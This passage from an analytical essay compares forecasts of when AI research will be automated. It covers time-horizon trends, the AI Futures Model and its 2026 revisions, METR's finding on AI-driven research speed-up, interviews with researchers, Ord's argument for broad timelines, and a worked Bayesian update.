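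The horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, horizons are about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check, and a third to half as long on a random selection of tasks inside AI companies. An AI with a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks would then have a horizon of about 320 hours on the easily checked tasks, which is longer than a working month, but only 5 to 8 hours on the companies' tasks. A forecaster who measures the trend on one kind of task and sets the requirement on another could be wrong by years.

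### Adding the time to cross the gaps

The benchmark-and-gaps method is meant to make the missing part of the forecast explicit. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, set out an early version. His endpoint was an AI that would speed up algorithmic progress to about five times its pace without any AI developed after 2024. He expected this to require AI that could do nearly all research engineering and choose experiments at least as well as a typical researcher at a leading company.

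He then looked for the most relevant benchmark and picked RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering problems. By extending the trend in scores, he estimated a roughly 50% chance that AI would reach the top of the benchmark by the end of 2025. Even then, he thought, four important gaps would remain:

- handling projects that take people much longer
- working with slower or less clear feedback
- working in large codebases
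- becoming much cheaper or faster than people

Lifland also allowed for gaps he had not thought of. He estimated how long AI would take to cross the gaps at the 2024 pace of progress, and adjusted for changes in computing power and for help from AI. He found it quite plausible that AI could reach the endpoint within a few years of mastering RE-Bench, and so by the end of 2028. The benchmark trend covers only the forecast up to the end of 2025, and the three years after that rest mostly on judgement. Lifland acknowledged this, and expected the argument to get stronger as researchers built harder tests and learned how fast AI was crossing the gaps.

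Suppose, for illustration, that the four gaps would take 12, 6, 6 and 3 months to cross. The total is 27 months if developers have to cross them one after another, but only 12 if they can work on all four at once. If AI makes research one and a half times as fast throughout, the 27 months become 18. Two forecasters could therefore agree with every estimate on the list and still get dates more than a year apart.

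One critic replied that the method is biased towards early dates. Developers can improve whatever they can measure, so benchmark scores rise quickly. A gap is by definition something nobody measures well, so progress on it should be slower. In 2025 the critic, a programmer, observed that models already beat him at coding tests but couldn't do his job for even an hour without constant help. Agents have since taken over a large part of programming, so at least some of the gaps he found hard to define were not permanent. But his argument about bias still applies to choosing research directions, where METR and Epoch AI continue to find models weak.

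Another critic pointed out that RE-Bench contains no problems that need a new research paradigm. If AI can't progress much further without one, success on the benchmark is weak evidence about the date. Lifland answered that he considers how much automated engineers would speed up all research, including the search for new paradigms. He accepted that the method is weaker if nearly all important progress comes from new paradigms.

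### Simulating the feedback

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, builds AI's help with research into a simulation called the AI Futures Model, whereas adding up gaps corrects for that help at the end. In the simulation, AI first automates coding and then research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Coding labour, taste and computing power together determine how fast software improves. Better software and more hardware produce more capable AI, which does more of the coding and has better taste. The group runs the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, and the spread of the results is its forecast.

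The model's first main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The company could still have good reason to employ programmers at that point. AI alone and people alone would get equal amounts done, but if people with AI were 20 times as productive as people without it, each alone would achieve only 5% of what they achieved together.

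In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo 2026). His colleague Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030. Kokotajlo gave four reasons. METR had released a new version of its time-horizon measurements, and newer models had extended the record. He had also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. And because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he had reduced the horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed, at 80% reliability, from three years to one.

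The last of these changes was a judgement about the requirement. On a plain exponential trend, cutting the requirement to a third saves 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new pace. Shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 saves another 13 or 14 months if nine doublings remain. Together, the two changes would explain a move as large as Kokotajlo's, so perhaps a third of it came from his impression of one model.

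METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) had criticised the AI Futures Model two months earlier for relying too heavily on time horizons. One setting controls whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the last, and changing it could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The model has 33 settings. Complex models can be more accurate, but they are also harder to understand and can fit past data too closely. METR's alternative has only eight settings, which makes its assumptions easier to inspect, though they could still be wrong.

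The AI Futures Project accepted much of this in August. It called the weaknesses of the time-horizon method "huge", and said it was unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. It added a method based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. If U is the uplift now and V is the uplift at the milestone, the simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 keeps doubling at a constant rate D:

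time to wait = D × log₂((V − 1)/(U − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that the Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to double 4.2 times, which would take 21 months and gives a date of about May 2028. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the full model's median value, adds less than four months, so the required level affects the date much less than it does in forecasts based on time horizons.

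The present level of uplift matters more. The wait would be 13 months if uplift is now 4, the average that Anthropic's staff reported in April, and 44 months if it is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound. The new method therefore no longer depends on a requirement that nobody knows, but it does depend on present uplift, which is hard to measure.

Another method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to the level the authors expect it to reach when the Automated Coder arrives. All three methods gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. But the same few people chose the settings for all three, and they acknowledge that their existing views may have subconsciously biased them. The authors also disagree with their own model in places. Brendan Halstead thought its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident, and lowered it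 to 60%. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes. He had done the same with the project's previous model, and now thinks that adjustment was right.

### The November revision

METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before changed these forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

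Kokotajlo and his fellow forecasters now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

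| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the gains in productivity that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match METR's finding | February 2027 |

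Most of these dates rely on about a year of data from one company, Anthropic, so they are less independent than the number of methods suggests. If its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or if something temporary caused part of the acceleration, several of the dates would be too early.

The February date is particularly doubtful. It is based only on simulated histories in which AI sped up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. In the median of these histories, AI's research taste already matched that of a typical researcher in September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the models' weak results on research tasks in Epoch AI's November tests. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May made the predicted dates later.

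A result that is very unlikely under a model may also mean that the model or the measurement is wrong. Suppose a forecaster fully trusted the model's 4%, and that METR would report a result like this 50% of the time if the speed-up were real and 10% of the time if it were not. She should then give only a 17% chance that the speed-up was real. Lifland and colleagues in effect trusted METR more than their own model, which seems reasonable given METR's access to Anthropic's data. But it's then odd to use the same model to predict what will happen next. They looked for what had gone wrong with the model and reached no strong conclusions.

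Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the finding is more significant than it seems. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, that labour must become four to nine times as productive. She raises her estimate to about tenfold to account for improvements getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold. If such gains compound, she writes, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

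Cotra's tenfold figure is far above the 2.5 that Kwa estimated in July for coding agents alone. If we put both into the August formula with Kokotajlo's other values, 10 gives a wait of about five months and 2.5 gives 18 months. The comparison is rough because the formula is about coding and Cotra's figure covers all research labour. It still shows that people who agree on how fast AI is improving can disagree by a year about how long the wait will be.

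In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) writes that he at first largely endorsed METR's findings but grew less comfortable with the conclusions people drew from them. He suspects that more computing power for experiments caused part of the acceleration. METR's conclusion about training computation doesn't rule this out, because experiments are a separate use of chips. He also objects that METR measured only progress towards automating AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer usually argue that the delay will come after that point, for example because AI will lack data from other fields, and METR's report contains no evidence against this argument.

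Davidson (2026) separates the same two questions in *Updates from METR report*. He moved strongly towards an earlier date for fully automated AI research, but only moderately towards thinking that an intelligence explosion would follow. The finding shows that better models add a lot of research labour. It also counts against the view that a shortage of computing power would prevent any large speed-up, since the pace of progress has already roughly doubled. But this shortage could still appear later, and Davidson considers an explosion far from inevitable.

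All the project's forecasts assume that development goes as fast as it technically can. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the project's model to estimate the effect of making companies wait before using each new AI system for AI research. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks. These delays are much smaller than the differences between the methods in the table, but a longer pause or an international agreement could matter more than any of the technical estimates.

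### What AI researchers expect

The people who build AI might have better information than outside modellers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other businesses and nonprofits. In interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, the researchers discussed whether and how AI would automate AI research, how companies would use such AI, and what risks and rules might follow.

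Seventeen researchers described a similar path. AI would first speed up people's research, then handle parts of projects while people set the direction, and finally run whole research cycles. They agreed much less about when this would happen and what would follow. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies.

The stages are hard to use as milestones because they overlap. One participant expected AI to make coding five times as fast in the first stage, and described the second as three to five times as fast. An observer could not tell from a fourfold gain which stage AI had reached. Four participants proposed tracking time horizons instead, from the one or two hours of 2025 to projects of more than 40 hours.

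Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer about deployment, half expected companies to use models that could do AI research only internally, and a fifth expected a public release. The most common reason for expecting secrecy was that releasing such a model would help competitors. If those who expected secrecy are right, outsiders may learn of the most informative milestones months late, and a forecast based on public models will lag behind companies' actual progress.

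The sample is small and probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers. They found some participants by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion", and others through personal connections. This selection may partly explain why participants agreed on a path, but it makes their disagreement about dates more striking.

### Where forecasts now stand

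The forecasts below are about different events, so the spread in dates overstates the disagreement somewhat. Greenblatt's come from a summary of his spring forecasts, *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*.

| Forecaster | Made in 2026 | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's simpler model | February | AI does 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Greenblatt | Spring | An AI company would rather lose its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020 | Median early 2031, with 19% by the end of 2027 and 30% by the end of 2028 |
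| Clark | May | AI could build its own successor without human help | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Ord | July | AI that could take over the world or at least double the pace of science | Median 2038 |
| Halstead | August | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |

Most of these forecasts predate METR's report, and the forecasters may have changed their minds since. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median of 2050, later than any of these forecasts, but for a broader event than automated AI research.

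Recent experience favours the earlier forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had also underestimated it. The heads of AI companies had been a little too optimistic, but a forecast that allowed six to 18 months for what they promised within six would have been fairly accurate.

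*AI 2027* has a similar record. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to 75%. A critic pointed out that benchmark scores and data centres had raised the average. By Lifland and Kokotajlo's own estimate, AI's speed-up of research, the measure that matters most for recursive self-improvement, was at only 17% of the predicted pace. They replied that this figure was low partly because they had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's starting point. By November they calculated that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario, so progress can be ahead on this measure even when it is behind on most others.

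A good forecasting record over 18 months is limited evidence about dates years away. A forecaster can also be right about the direction of progress but wrong about its speed. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research tested this by working out which capabilities AI would need at each stage for the prediction to come true. Redwood put the chance of that at about 6%.

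### Ord's case for broad timelines

Toby Ord thinks most of these forecasts are too narrow. In an interview recorded in July 2026, he gave a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% range from about three years away to more than a hundred. He could not rule out its arrival within nine months.

He argues that we can't tell from progress on benchmarks how many benchmarks remain. AI repeatedly goes from poor scores to nearly perfect ones, and people then notice another ability that it lacks. This might happen once more, or ten more times. Even if METR's trend continues exactly, nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to human-level AI.

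Ord also expects some sources of progress to slow. Companies increased computing power quickly by spending more and by taking over existing chips, and they can't do either indefinitely. The largest recent gains came in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check millions of attempts. An AI that learned to run a café this way would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. If larger systems haven't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, Ord would suspect that building it requires new ideas, which might take decades.

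This explains why his range has such a long upper end. A forecast given as a single year can hide a range like this. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Both can be true, because a forecaster could give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think the event would more likely than not come after 2029.

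Evidence since July has weakened part of Ord's case. He doubted that AI research was mainly programming and thought that choosing experiments and inventing new methods might hold progress back. METR has since found a large acceleration, even though AI has not clearly mastered either skill. But much of Ord's range concerns what happens after AI research speeds up, and METR's finding is only indirect evidence about that. A range this wide is also hard to prove wrong. Someone deciding what to do in 2027 will learn more from his probability for that year than from his median.

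Ord doesn't think uncertainty is a reason to wait. A five-year project might lose 20% or even half of its expected value because AI could arrive first, but it would still be worth doing if it could achieve ten times as much as a shorter one. He wants governments to prepare for early AI while building institutions that will take years to become useful.

### Judging a new milestone

When someone claims that a new milestone brings recursive self-improvement nearer, a forecaster can check the claim in five steps. She names the event she is forecasting, works out how the milestone relates to it, looks for evidence of the lead time between them, recalls her earlier forecast, and decides how far to change it. METR's November finding is a good test case.

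Suppose a forecaster is predicting when AI research will be fully automated, meaning that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with only human ones. If she were predicting an intelligence explosion instead, she would need the extra evidence that Tadepalli and Davidson discuss.

METR's finding is closely related to recursive self-improvement, because an AI that speeds up AI research is already doing part of the work and helps developers build the AI that would do the rest. But the finding covers only progress on well-specified tasks, and research judgement could improve more slowly.

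Nobody has seen an AI company go from a twofold speed-up to full automation, so there are no past cases to show how long that takes. Forecasters have only extrapolations, which range from February 2027 to mid-2028 and share much of their data. If the February 2027 date were right, AI should already be close to running good research projects without help, but it had not managed this in published tests. That makes February look too early, though companies may have better models that outsiders have not tested.

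For her earlier forecast, she might take Greenblatt's 19% chance by the end of 2027. She then has to judge how much more likely METR's result would be if automation were coming by then. Suppose she gives such a result a 60% chance in that case and a 20% chance otherwise. Her new probability is:

(0.19 × 0.6) / (0.19 × 0.6 + 0.81 × 0.2) ≈ 41%

This is a large change, but automation by the end of 2027 is still less likely than not. Her probability would pass 50% only if she thought the result more than 4.3 times as likely with automation coming by then as without it. She might reasonably choose a ratio below three, because Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3. With a ratio of 1.5, her probability would rise to 26%.

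Someone who started at 5% would reach 14% with the threefold ratio, and someone who started at 50% would reach 75%. The two could agree on how much METR's finding should change the odds and still disagree about how likely automation is to come in 2027.
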